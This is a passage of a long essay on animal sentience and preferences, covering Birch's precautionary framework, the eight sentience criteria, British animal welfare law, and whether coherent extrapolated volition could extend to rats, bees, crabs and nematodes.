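| Automatic affective competition | It feels, remembers or imagines both at once, and the stronger feeling wins without any reasoning | Yes |
| Attention capture | Thirst and cold compete before either becomes conscious, and the rat feels only the winner, which drives it to act | Yes |
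| Affectively learned habits | Earlier crossings felt good overall and built a habit, so it need not feel anything when it sets off | Yes, during learning |
| Unconscious capture | An unfelt state of thirst suppresses its unfelt response to cold | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal built the habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution gave it an inflexible rule that balances thirst against cold well enough | No |

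Brown and Birch's example of unconscious capture is a hungry worm that becomes less sensitive to a harmful barrier. The mechanisms can work together. For instance, a rat might at first choose based on what it feels and later choose out of habit. Brown and Birch don't claim that their list of mechanisms is complete.

Some experiments could distinguish between these mechanisms. If a bad experience captures attention, it should interfere with other demanding tasks, and interfere more as it gets worse. Making the drink unappealing, as Adams did with the pellets, would show whether the rat crosses from habit. But it wouldn't show whether felt or unfelt rewards built that habit, which is the difference that matters here.

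Brown and Birch therefore look for features that make the first four mechanisms more likely. These include the ones that would strengthen the evidence from fish, such as combining several senses, using memory and representing the options. Another is a fast, centralised way of deciding that takes over from slower ones as a stimulus becomes more intense. They think the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees each have some of these features, while those of nematodes have none.

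"None" may be slightly too strong. The worm at the fructose ring combines smell with a sense of how concentrated its surroundings are. Ghosh and colleagues' computer model suggests that tyramine builds up and fades over minutes, and they propose that this works as a kind of memory for danger. Zalucki and colleagues cite experiments in which worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze and kept turning the correct way after researchers removed the food cues. Brown and Birch themselves say worms may be able to learn about places.

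The worm most clearly seems to lack a representation of the things it is choosing between. Diacetyl is an odour, not food, and there is no sign that the worm responds to anything beyond the odour. It moves forward, slows, reverses or turns according to the balance of attractive and aversive signals. By contrast, a hermit crab combines a shell's size, weight and fit into one assessment, and a bee flies to a colour because of what it found there earlier.

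This account would be more convincing if anyone had tested it in people, who can say what they feel. Brown and Birch say it is unclear whether anyone has studied whether people could make trade-offs just as well without consciousness. Nor does anyone know whether the species that make trade-offs also tend to pass other proposed tests of sentience. So the features on their list remain reasonable guesses about what goes with feeling.

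### Can a preference matter if nobody feels it?

Suppose the worm feels nothing but still behaves as if it ranks one mixture of bacteria above another. Is there any moral reason to give it the mixture it ranks higher?

On one view, the worm's choices give an AI nothing to respect if the worm has no feelings. David DeGrazia, a philosopher at George Washington University, defends what he calls sentientism, the view that sentience is of fundamental moral importance, and he notes that Birch endorses it too. On a strong version, a being without feelings can't be harmed in any way that gives others a reason to care. If nothing is ever good or bad from the worm's point of view, then keeping it from its preferred food gives us no more reason to care than opening a window near a thermostat does.

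Others think having aims can be enough. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 1999 that we can appropriately sympathise with a creature whose desires are frustrated even if it has no conscious feelings. David Chalmers imagines beings that are conscious but never feel pleasure or suffering, and thinks killing one would still be seriously wrong. Dawkins's definition of animal welfare also leaves out feeling.

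Ordinary human preferences give this view some support. A man may want his letters burned after his death, or want his wife to be faithful whether or not he would ever find out. If she is unfaithful and he never learns of it, many people think something bad has happened to him, although he feels no worse. So it seems that thwarting a preference can be bad even when it causes no bad feeling.

A defender of sentientism can accept all of this, because feeling might determine who has moral claims without limiting what those claims are about. The husband matters because he can feel, and once he matters, so do his wishes about things he will never experience. On this view, an AI could give weight to a sentient animal's unfelt preferences without giving any to a slime mould's.

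Those who think that having aims is enough need to say which aims count. If consistent choice were sufficient, the machine that swings between two streams of bacteria would have a moral claim to keep swinging. A more plausible requirement is goal-directed action, which Adams and Dickinson tested in rats by devaluing food pellets. Worms can learn to avoid an attractive odour after repeatedly smelling it without food. But this changes their response to the odour directly, so, unlike the rats, they need not know what their actions bring about.

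The worm therefore doesn't clearly qualify on either view. The disagreement matters more in practice for bees, which act on remembered outcomes and may or may not feel anything. Sentientism seems the better guide for them. The imagined beings without feelings are persuasive mainly when they are much like people, with plans they have thought about and could defend. It is much harder to see what is lost when a simpler creature without feelings fails to get what it was heading for, and those who say something is lost haven't really explained what.

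### What an AI could take a nematode to want

An AI could predict fairly well how a group of worms will divide their feeding between these two bacteria at untested densities. It could also predict that more worms will risk crossing a fructose barrier after an hour without food. These predictions give the AI a preference to respect only if the worm's rankings are felt, or if some unfelt rankings matter. Birch doesn't treat nematodes as sentience candidates, but he considers them an investigation priority, so the AI shouldn't assume that they feel nothing.

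An AI that gave the worm the benefit of the doubt would still have to be careful about what it gave the worm. Worms crawl towards diacetyl, but a worm would starve on a plate that smelled of diacetyl and had no bacteria. The utility function that fits the worms' choices wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it scores mixtures of two kinds of bacteria but doesn't capture what makes one mixture better for the worm than another.

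The AI couldn't rely on the worm's tolerance for danger either. It could keep a hungry worm inside the ring by adding tyramine to the plate, but the worm would be just as short of food. If the AI measured how much worms wanted to get out by how many crossed, it would have reduced the want without helping the worms. Putting bacteria inside the ring would be better, and would work whether or not the worm feels its hunger.

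## Birch's framework: deciding without knowing who is sentient

Giving a laboratory worm the benefit of the doubt takes only a smear of bacteria, but giving it to every animal that could conceivably feel something would take far more. Anyone who wants to be cautious therefore needs a way to decide which possibilities to take seriously. Birch offers one in *The Edge of Sentience*. He doubts that science will soon settle which animals are sentient, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he gives no theory of consciousness more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct. In his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he therefore replaces the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" He argues that current evidence can answer the new question, even for people who favour different theories.

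### What the labels mean

An animal is a sentience candidate for Birch if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

1. It shows a realistic possibility that the animal is sentient, which policymakers whose decisions affect the animal would be irresponsible to ignore.
2. It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare, and to design precautions and assess them.

The first condition requires positive evidence of sentience, though the evidence need not show that the animal is probably sentient. Being unable to rule sentience out is not enough, because at present we can rule it out in very few cases. Calling something "irresponsible" is also a value judgement, and Birch accepts that declaring an animal a candidate is partly an ethical decision.

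The second condition excludes worries that give no guidance. In the podcast, Birch imagines someone who warns us not to use antibacterial soap on Tuesdays, because it causes bacteria unbearable pain, but says Wednesdays are fine. We can't prove that bacteria feel nothing, but this person has no evidence for treating the two days differently.

An animal is an investigation priority if it is not a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly lead us to recognise it as one, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one. A farmed snail can meet these conditions. A snail we understand just as poorly, living on a seabed that humans never disturb, would not be affected by human activity, so research on it is less urgent.

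To decide which possibilities are realistic, Birch sorts theories by the brain mechanisms that sentience would need if they were true. He thinks researchers who disagree about which position is right can still agree that these five deserve attention:

| What sentience requires | Which animals could be sentient |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms found only in primate brains | Primates |
| The neocortex | Mammals |
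| The neocortex, or something that does its job, such as the pallium in birds | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| The midbrain | All vertebrates |
| The midbrain, or something that does its job | Vertebrates and some invertebrates |

Other views have too little evidence behind them to guide policy. Sentience can't depend on language, for example, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can later describe what they experienced. It also can't depend simply on having many neurons, because people born without a cerebellum can have otherwise normal cognitive development, even though the cerebellum normally has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion. Severed spinal cords, plants and single-celled organisms are neither candidates nor priorities.

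### Three principles and four tests

Calling an animal a candidate has consequences because of three principles, which Birch hopes people of any reasonable moral or religious outlook could accept:

1. We ought, at the very least, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether deliberately or through recklessness or negligence.
2. If an animal is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to take decisions that risk making it suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate. We should reach a decision even though people will disagree.
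3. Informed, inclusive and democratic processes should judge what is proportionate, and should revisit the question regularly and whenever important new evidence appears.

Suffering is gratuitous if it comes from an activity that nothing could justify, such as torturing an animal for fun, or from a defensible activity done with too few precautions. Under the second principle, a cook who privately believes that crabs feel nothing can't use that belief to excuse boiling them alive. He has a duty to find out why scientists think he may be wrong. But being a sentience candidate doesn't determine which precautions an animal should get. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, we might conclude that nothing we could do for them would be worth the burden.

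Four tests decide whether a precaution is proportionate. Take a proposed rule that kitchens must stun lobsters before boiling them.

The test for *permissibility in principle* is whether the measure could ever be acceptable, given our shared values and the human rights that international law treats as absolute. A stunning rule violates none of these rights.

A rule is *adequate* if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would. The rule has trouble meeting this test. In one study, crayfish and lobsters dropped into boiling water showed intense nervous activity for more than a minute, and sometimes for two and a half. Electrical stunning caused something like a seizure, after which the animals were unresponsive, and it reduced the crayfish's nervous response to boiling but did not eliminate it. Birch therefore recommends stunning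 the animal, quickly destroying its nervous system with a blade or spike, and only then boiling it.

*Reasonable necessity* rules out burdens beyond what adequacy requires. Slaughterhouse workers in England must complete a three-month training programme. Birch thinks that this might be excessive for people who kill lobsters, but that a one-day course would not be.

A measure is *consistent* if it fits our attitude to comparable risks. Most people would be appalled to see someone boil a bird alive, so a society that lets people boil lobsters alive should have a reason other than prejudice.

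Birch would put these questions to a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens. Scientists would estimate how far each option reduces the risk, and the citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable. He doesn't want ethicists to decide, because he thinks nobody is an expert on how a society should rank its conflicting values. If a panel concluded after proper deliberation that there should be no limit on torturing octopuses, he would accept the verdict as public policy, though not for his own private life. He expects no informed panel anywhere to reach that verdict.

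### The eight criteria and the anxious crayfish

In 2021, Birch led a review at the London School of Economics for the British government, which wanted to know whether a new animal welfare law should cover any invertebrates. His team examined more than 300 studies of cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and shrimps. They updated a list of seven criteria drawn up by a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics in 1991, which was vague about behaviour and too focused on opioids. The new list has eight:

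1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or its own body chemistry change its response to harm, as they would if they eased pain or distress.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs between harm and reward.
6. It protects injuries flexibly, for example by guarding or grooming the wound, in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
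7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond linking two stimuli that overlap in time.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics, or puts getting them ahead of other needs.

The team rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion, using a scale adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They agreed the ratings through discussion, without a formula. "Very high" meant that the evidence left no reasonable doubt, "high" that it was strong but not conclusive, and "medium" that there was some concern about its reliability. "Low" meant that there was little evidence or that it was evenly balanced, and "very low" that it was seriously inadequate or missing. Low confidence therefore doesn't mean that an animal probably fails a criterion. Penaeid shrimps, the group that includes most farmed "king prawns", scored high only for nociceptors,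 mostly because hardly anyone has studied them. Octopuses scored high or very high on at least seven criteria.

Experiments on crayfish at the University of Bordeaux provide an example of this evidence. Researchers put crayfish in a maze with light and dark arms. Crayfish stressed by electric fields became much less willing to enter the light arms. The researchers then injected some of the stressed animals with chlordiazepoxide, a human anti-anxiety drug sold under names such as Librium. These crayfish went back to exploring the light arms, while stressed crayfish injected with salt water did not. In a later experiment, crayfish attacked by another crayfish also avoided the light, and the drug had a similar effect.

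After the shocks, the crayfish avoided light, which had not harmed them, so the shocks seem to have changed how they valued the options in the maze. Stress alone would not count as evidence, because every living thing reacts when something disturbs it. The drug reversed the change and sent the crayfish back into the light, which it would not have done if it had merely made them sluggish.

The team counted this towards the fourth criterion because an anti-anxiety drug changed the behaviour in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that crayfish feel anxious. Crayfish with more serotonin in their brains avoided the light more, whereas serotonin reduces anxiety in vertebrates, so the chemistry isn't entirely the same as ours. The researchers called the state "anxiety-like", and like the shaken bees' pessimism, it could be useful to the animal without being felt.

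The experiments also used a single species. Birch's team would extend the result to lobsters and other crayfish, which belong to the same branch of the decapods, more readily than to crabs or shrimps. Refusing to generalise at all would be inconsistent. Most mammal species have never been studied for sentience, and we don't consider their sentience unknown for that reason.

### The verdicts

By 2024, Birch had extended the exercise well beyond the animals that the government asked about:

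| Animals | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All adult vertebrates | Candidates | Shared midbrain mechanisms, with supporting behaviour in some species |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Candidates | Strong evidence on most of the eight criteria, especially for octopuses |
| Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and most other decapods | Candidates | Behaviour, and brain regions that combine the senses |
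| All adult insects | Candidates | The central complex, with supporting behaviour in bees and flies |
| Penaeid shrimps | Investigation priority | Almost no studies, and much smaller versions of those brain regions |
| Insect larvae | Investigation priority | A central complex that is still developing |
| Spiders | Investigation priority | Suggestive hunting behaviour but few relevant tests |
| Snails, slugs and other gastropods | Investigation priority | Only simple forms of learning found so far |
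| Nematode worms | Investigation priority | Trade-offs that seem not to involve representing the options |

Two of the priorities show how hard these judgments can be. When a *Portia* jumping spider sees two walkways to its prey, one with a gap too wide to jump, it looks them over and takes the unbroken one, even if it is longer. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson think the spider plans its route. Louise Barrett replies that it could follow a few simple rules, such as changing the direction of its scan whenever it sees a break in a line. Cross and Jackson answer that her rules don't explain why it takes the shorter of two unbroken paths. Nobody has yet tested whether these spiders learn to avoid places where something hurt them, as octopuses do.

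Pond snails surface to breathe less often if experimenters punish them for it, so they seem to learn from consequences. Researchers have produced a similar effect in clusters of nerve cells removed from a sea slug, and even in single neurons. Like the severed spinal cord, these cases show that such learning can occur in tissue we would not expect to feel anything. People seem to need awareness for somewhat harder tasks, in which different cues call for different responses, but nobody has given gastropods a task like that.

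### From fish to insects

The claim about all adult insects is the boldest of these verdicts. Scientists have named about 1 million species of insect and only about 45,000 species of vertebrate, so it makes most known animal species sentience candidates. Birch argues for it by comparing insects with fish:

1. On one serious theory, developed by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, sentience comes from a control system centred on the midbrain. This system combines the senses with information about the body's movements and needs into a single model, which the animal uses to choose what to do next.
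2. All fish have the relevant brain regions. Although good behavioural evidence comes from only a few species, we should treat every adult fish as a candidate, including sharks and lampreys.
3. In insects, the central complex does a similar job, as Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have argued. It has changed little across the insects, and there is good behavioural evidence from a few species, mainly bees and fruit flies.
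4. It would be a double standard to generalise from a few species to all fish but refuse to do so for insects.

The weak premise is that a structure doing a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain is enough for sentience. Fish inherited their midbrain from an ancestor they share with us, while the insect central complex is a different structure that works in a comparable way. If sentience is like arithmetic, which both an electronic calculator and a box of gears can do, the materials and details don't matter, and the central complex may be enough. But if it depends on the particular way vertebrate neurons carry out the process, an insect could do the same general kind of processing and feel nothing. Someone who thinks the vertebrate midbrain itself is necessary can therefore consistently accept every fish and reject every insect.

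Birch acknowledges that many people will doubt this premise, but replies that it only has to be a realistic possibility, and it corresponds to the last row of his table of theories. That is a fair defence, but it means that insects are included because of the decision to take that last row seriously, and the appeal to consistency matters less than it seems to. He also points out that consistency can work in the other direction, since a different panel of experts might reasonably move sharks, lampreys and most insects down to investigation priorities while keeping bees and fruit flies as candidates.

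Birch proposes some protection for investigation priorities too, so that less depends on such close calls. A company that wants to farm insects or other animals not covered by welfare rules would need a licence. It would have to follow a code of practice written by independent experts and, if necessary, pay for the research behind it. This would apply to farmed larvae as well as adults.

When told that insects are sentience candidates, people sometimes ask whether they must stop driving. Birch expects an informed panel to reject a ban on driving as more than is reasonably necessary. Being a sentience candidate also does not imply having rights. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) calls giving robust rights to individual insects untenable.

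### How many criteria are enough?

The 2021 review treated high or very high confidence on five of the eight criteria as "strong evidence of sentience", enough to include an animal in welfare law. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) observe that few people had defended the threshold of five, and they defend it by drawing on history.

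In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a few species to all warm-blooded animals, including some birds. Fischer and colleagues reviewed the research available in 1969 and found that birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Today, cockroaches and flies each meet six. Fischer and colleagues argue that if lawmakers were right to protect birds on weaker evidence, five out of eight is a demanding enough standard.

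One objection is that people in 1970 already had good reason to think birds were sentient, whatever the experiments showed. Fischer and colleagues reply that it was much easier then to regard birds as automata, because behaviourism was influential in psychology and many scientists thought consciousness required a neocortex.

I find this only partly convincing. We may approve of the 1970 decision because later research supported it, rather than because the evidence was good enough at the time. The law also left out birds used in research and farming, so it imposed little cost on the industries that used the most birds. We therefore can't use it to judge how much evidence should justify a more expensive decision.

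Fischer and colleagues also suggest three ways to avoid classing unfeeling animals as sentient without missing many that feel:

- *Separate a gap from a negative result.* At present an animal scores nothing on a criterion whether nobody has looked for the trait or researchers have looked and found that it isn't there. Only the second is evidence against sentience.
- *Weight the criteria.* Seeking painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points. An animal with weak evidence of the first and robust evidence of the second would then score 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
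- *Use evolutionary relationships.* Fleas have no direct evidence of nociceptors, but they are close relatives of flies, and every insect studied so far has genes for some of the channels that detect harm. Evidence about bees is a poorer guide to their own order, because most species in it are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps.

They expect these changes to affect which precautions insects deserve, but not whether insects deserve any. Since 2021, Birch has relied less on the count of criteria, and he treats the number needed as a judgement call.

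### Pain, values and the choice of risks

All eight criteria concern pain or something close to it, so reviewers could overlook an animal that feels pleasure, boredom or fear but does not respond to injury as a mammal does. Birch concedes this and says he might have chosen differently if he had started from scratch. His team kept the focus on pain because long or intense pain is an especially serious welfare problem, and because most of the available experiments were about pain. He now accepts other evidence, such as play, attention and planning, as grounds for considering an animal a sentience candidate.

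In *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, Lane and Clayton (2026) propose that the law use the eight criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, and then describe the animal's experience in five domains to find where captivity impoverishes it. This would give an octopus keeper more guidance than a warning about injuries.

Another response to the criteria was to ask for better tests. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, answer that a framework for judging existing evidence differs from an agenda for future research. A government drafting a law does need the framework, but limiting it to existing evidence favours animals that scientists happen to have studied, and the category of investigation priority only partly makes up for that.

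The division of labour between experts and citizens is harder to defend. In *The Edge of Sentience*, experts decide which animals are candidates and the public decides what to do about them. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, objects that this doesn't take enough account of the values within the science itself. For example, Birch admits that the judgement about insects is delicate and that another panel could decide otherwise, yet citizens would take part only after the experts had made it. His plain confidence ratings let citizens question the experts, but don't give them a say in how much evidence is enough.

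Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks for a clearer account of why avoiding a mistaken denial of sentience should take priority and which kind of risk aversion the framework assumes. Birch's general answer is that experts have repeatedly been too confident that others feel nothing. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that surgeons performed major operations on infants without anaesthesia until the 1980s.

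Different kinds of caution can still conflict, as one of Birch's examples shows. Younger insect larvae are less likely to be sentient than older ones, so a farmer might kill them as early as possible. But younger larvae are smaller, so producing the same amount of protein would mean farming many more of them. If they are sentient, the total suffering could be greater. Someone who wants to minimise the chance that any given larva suffers would choose differently from someone who wants to minimise expected total suffering.

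Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, worries that seeking agreement among very different moral outlooks will produce only a minimal standard of protection. Birch accepts that his principles are thin, because stronger ones would lose the agreement he needs. They can still support firm measures, such as a ban on octopus farming, which he thinks would be proportionate because octopuses are solitary, aggressive towards each other and easily injured, and sometimes eat their own arms under stress.

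Scientists who disagree about the evidence still see some value in Birch's project. Briffa thinks simpler processes could explain the hermit crab results, and Sneddon led the early work on pain in trout. In *On the edge of science?* (2026), they conclude together that problems remain in defining sentience and making the definition measurable, but that Birch's book makes a compelling case for continuing to investigate it.

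### What British law has done with it

British law first protected an invertebrate in the early 1990s, when the government extended its rules on animal experiments to only one of about 300 octopus species, the common octopus. The government's advisers weren't certain that octopuses could suffer but thought they should have the benefit of the doubt.

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires ministers to pay "all due regard" to the welfare of sentient animals when they make policy, and set up an Animal Sentience Committee to check that they do. The first draft covered only vertebrates, but the government added all cephalopods and decapods after the 2021 review. Birch's team considered excluding penaeid shrimps but advised against it because officials across government would struggle to apply such an unfamiliar distinction. The Act therefore covers some animals that Birch counts only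 as investigation priorities, but not the insects he counts as candidates.

It also applies to ministers, not to cooks or farmers. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reproduces an open letter of 26 November 2026 in which 126 academics and professionals ask the government to close gaps in the legal protection of these animals. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are protected in experiments but not under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty. Crabs, lobsters and shrimps have some protection when they are killed, but not under the 2006 Act or the rules on experiments. Birch thinks boiling a lobster alive is arguably already illegal in Britain, but the law is too ambiguous for a prosecution to be likely. Switzerland and New Zealand explicitly ban it unless the animal is stunned first.

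The letter's other request is for a standing process to review which animals the Sentience Act covers. Ministers can add animals to the Act, but no procedure determines when new evidence should make them consider it, although Birch's third principle calls for regular review. The Animal Sentience Committee had raised both problems in January 2026, and the signatories think the second is especially pressing for farmed insects.

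### What candidature leaves out

If an animal is a sentience candidate, an AI has reason to take precautions against making it suffer, but the AI may not know what the animal prefers. Birch's second condition requires enough evidence to identify risks to welfare, and evidence that boiling water triggers intense activity in a lobster's nerves may meet it. All adult insects are candidates because of a brain structure they share, but experimenters have offered choices to very few of the million known insect species.

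Two of the eight criteria involve preferences, since an animal that makes trade-offs or seeks out painkillers is ranking one thing above another. But reviewers use these rankings only as evidence that the animal feels. A high rating for trade-offs in hermit crabs doesn't include which shell a crab would rather have or what it would put up with to keep it.

The crayfish experiments have the same gap. They give an AI a good reason not to shock crayfish, and perhaps to protect them from aggressive neighbours. They don't show whether a stressed crayfish wants the drug, a darker place to hide or no more shocks, because the researchers injected the drug and never let the animals choose it. An AI that added the drug to the water of a crowded crayfish farm might make the animals bolder without changing what had alarmed them.

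A citizens' panel can't supply the missing information about what an animal prefers either. In Birch's process, welfare experts and organisations represent the animals, and the citizens apply their own values to what they hear. They could decide that farming octopuses would be cruel without knowing which of two decent tanks an octopus would choose.

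## Whether an animal's preferences can be extrapolated

An experimenter could find out which of two tanks an octopus prefers by letting it choose. Some proposals for advanced AI depend on what a creature would want if it understood its situation better, which is harder to find out. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a simple case of this kind of extrapolation. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade, because she would probably have asked for it if she had looked inside. You can ask her afterwards whether you guessed right, but nobody can ask a hermit crab, and some animals may not have extrapolated preferences at all.

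### Fred, the diamond and everyone else

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, only one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because in a sense he still wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

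CEV applies this to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would wish if they:

- *knew more*, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better, as when a week's reflection turns up a much simpler way to reach a banana;
- *were more the people they wished they were*, so that the AI doesn't carry out a murder for a man who hates his enemy but wishes he were free of hatred;
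- *had grown up farther together*, since people change each other's minds.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should do all this "as we wish that extrapolated", so a person's volition should reflect only the desires they would want it to reflect. The AI would leave each person's brain unchanged and use a model of their mind to predict what they would want with more knowledge and time to think. It would then act where the extrapolated wishes agreed, giving more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones.

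*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes extending coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) from humans to all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. Under this "Sentientist CEV", a superintelligent AI should do what all these beings would agree on wanting if they thought for much longer in better conditions. The AI would extrapolate the wishes only of beings that already exist, adding new beings as they came into existence. If it also counted beings it expected to create, it could create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and spend its efforts on pleasing them.

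Moret's main argument is an analogy with an AI that extrapolates only the volition of its company's chief executive, or only the volitions of men. After long reflection, the chief executive might come to care about everyone else as much as himself, but nobody left out would want to depend on that. Moret thinks animals shouldn't have to depend on human goodwill either, and that factory farming is evidence of how little of it they can expect. The harm could also become much larger than it is now, because people who love nature might spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets, or run simulations detailed enough to contain animals that suffer. If the AI had to give direct weight to those animals' volitions, their wish not to suffer would almost certainly lead it to stop this.

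According to Arbital, the rival view is that animals should count only through extrapolated humans' concern for them, and even a small but determined minority of those humans could make this concern decisive. On that view, an AI would have to know what is good for a crab but would not need to extrapolate the crab's own preferences.

Moret presents his argument as strong but says other reasons might outweigh it. An AI that tried to do what every sentient being wants but got it slightly wrong might create vast numbers of digital minds without noticing that they were suffering. People who don't want animals to have a say might also resist the proposal so fiercely that animals ended up worse off. In later work, Moret, Peter Singer and colleagues (2025, *AI Alignment*) argue more modestly that we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so without significant sacrifice. Following this principle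 doesn't require extrapolating animals' preferences.

### Twenty quadrillion ants

Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which is probably a weaker requirement than Birch's for candidature. Ants would easily meet it. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic said there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants and worried that an AI that gave them equal consideration would have a duty to replace humans with insects, since the resources that support one person could support many millions of ants.

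Moret replied that the AI should weight each being's interests by the probability that the being is sentient, multiplied by how strong its interests would be if it were. The number of ants limits how much this helps, because there are about 2.5 million of them for each of the world's 8 billion people. Ants as a group would count for less than humans only if each ant's weight were below 1/2,500,000 of a person's. If the chance that ants are sentient is one in ten, their interests would have to be less than 1/250,000 as strong as ours. They may be that weak, but nobody has evidence for such a figure.

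The critic then asked what would happen if biologists proved that dust mites are sentient. Moret answered that the AI would act on what mites or ants would want after extrapolation, not on what they want now, and would look for the outcome that satisfied the most extrapolated volitions together. It would let humans go extinct only if no physically possible outcome respected more of everyone's wishes. The extrapolated ants might, for instance, want the AI to raise real ants to superhuman intelligence. Moret thought human extinction unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and he said the critic's comments had lowered his confidence in putting the proposal into practice.

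Moret's answer about mites works only if an ant has an extrapolated volition that could differ from what it wants now. His argument about suffering doesn't need this, because an animal in agony already wants the agony to stop. To show that animals can be extrapolated, Moret argues that every sentient being has goals simply because it is sentient, at least the goals of having good experiences and being free of bad ones. He adds that if an AI can extrapolate a human mind, it can probably extrapolate a simpler one. But a mind that is easy to model can still be hard to extrapolate. Each clause of CEV changes something in a mind, such as a belief, a line of thought or a wish about oneself, so an AI can't apply a clause to an animal that lacks what that clause changes.

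### Knowing more

An AI can extrapolate Fred's choice because it has two parts: what he expects to find in each box, and how much he wants it. In the standard model of choice under uncertainty, these combine as follows:

worth of an option = sum over its possible outcomes of (chance of the outcome × value of the outcome to the chooser)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diamond is worth 10 to Fred and an empty box 0, and that he thinks the diamond has a 70 per cent chance of being in box A and a 30 per cent chance of being in box B. Box A is then worth 7 to him and box B 3. An AI that knows the diamond is in box B corrects these probabilities but keeps his values, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The AI can do the same for an animal only if the animal has expectations that can be mistaken and a ranking of outcomes that stays the same when the AI corrects those expectations.

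Rats seem to have both. Experiments that made food pellets unappealing to rats showed that what a rat expects from a lever is separate from how much it likes the result. If someone secretly loaded the lever with a kind of pellet that had once made the rat ill, an AI could reasonably conclude that the rat would rather not press it. But while Fred presumably knows how much he likes diamonds, a rat that is no longer thirsty keeps working for a drink until it has tasted the drink in that state. For a rat, knowing more therefore has to include finding out how much it values an outcome now.

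Suppose a forager bee has learned that pink feeders hold strong sugar water, and someone has since refilled them with plain water. She flies to pink because her memory is now false, much as Fred asks for box A. If the AI corrected the memory in its model of her, the modeled bee would probably go elsewhere.

Hermit crabs can also be wrong by their own standards. When researchers lengthen a crab's claws with wax, it misjudges the size of shells. An AI could correct that error by working out how the crab would rank the same shells with its ordinary claws, without introducing any concept the crab lacks. As far as anyone knows, though, crabs can be mistaken only about features of shells that they can detect by inspection, such as size, weight, fit and whether something else is inside.

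The nematode is the hard case for extrapolation. It crawls towards the smell of diacetyl whether or not there are bacteria nearby, and nothing in its known circuits suggests that it expects to find any. An AI therefore has no mistaken expectation to correct. The AI could weaken the model worm's attraction to the smell, as happens in real worms that smell an odour repeatedly without food. This would change the worm's behaviour but, unlike showing Fred the inside of a box, would not correct a mistake.

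### Thinking longer, and wishing to be different

For "thought faster" to make a difference, a creature needs a decision process that would give different results if it ran longer or used more neurons. Yudkowsky wants the AI to stick to straightforward extensions of the thinking a mind already does.

A rat's preferences can be extrapolated in at least one way. A rat that has had long practice at pressing a lever for food keeps pressing from habit after it no longer wants the food. It would probably stop if it acted on what it knew rather than from habit, since rats with less practice do stop.

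Improving bees' thinking can lead them to opposite answers. Procenko and colleagues found that shaken bees were less likely than undisturbed ones to treat an ambiguous colour as a good sign. Their model attributes part of each bee's choice to noise, which a bee with more neurons might reduce. If the AI removed all the noise from the model, the undisturbed bee would always treat the ambiguous colour as good and the shaken bee never would. Each bee would be more consistent, but only information about the reward could settle which of them is right.

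Hermit crabs give little basis for extrapolation. A crab that inspects a shell for longer gains more information without thinking more, and the University of Plymouth experiments found no sign of insight or planning that extra time could improve. The worm adds up attractive and aversive signals, and a faster worm would reach the same balance sooner. Its tyramine loop takes minutes to build up, so speeding up only part of the circuit might change how many worms cross a barrier, but there would be no reason to call their choices better considered.

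The clause about being who we wish we were requires wants about one's own wants. A smoker, for example, can crave a cigarette and wish he didn't. None of the experiments on rats, crabs, bees or worms shows anything like this. The injured rats that returned to where they had received clonidine wanted their pain to stop, but there is no sign that they wanted to mind pain less. Researchers could look for a simple version by letting an animal lock away a tempting food before it appears. An animal that did so would be putting its later interests ahead of its present appetite, though this would still be far from wishing to be a different sort of animal.

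"As we wish that extrapolated" also requires a view about which of one's desires should count. A person can say, "Don't hold me to what I agree to when I'm starving." A hungry mouse feels an injury less than a well-fed one does, but as far as we can tell it has no opinion about whether an AI should go by its hungry or its well-fed preferences, so somebody else has to choose for it.

These two clauses let a person guide their own extrapolation. A person could become wiser in many ways, and the AI can use their wish to be kinder or braver to choose among them. All four animals seem to lack such wishes.

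### A crab about to be crushed

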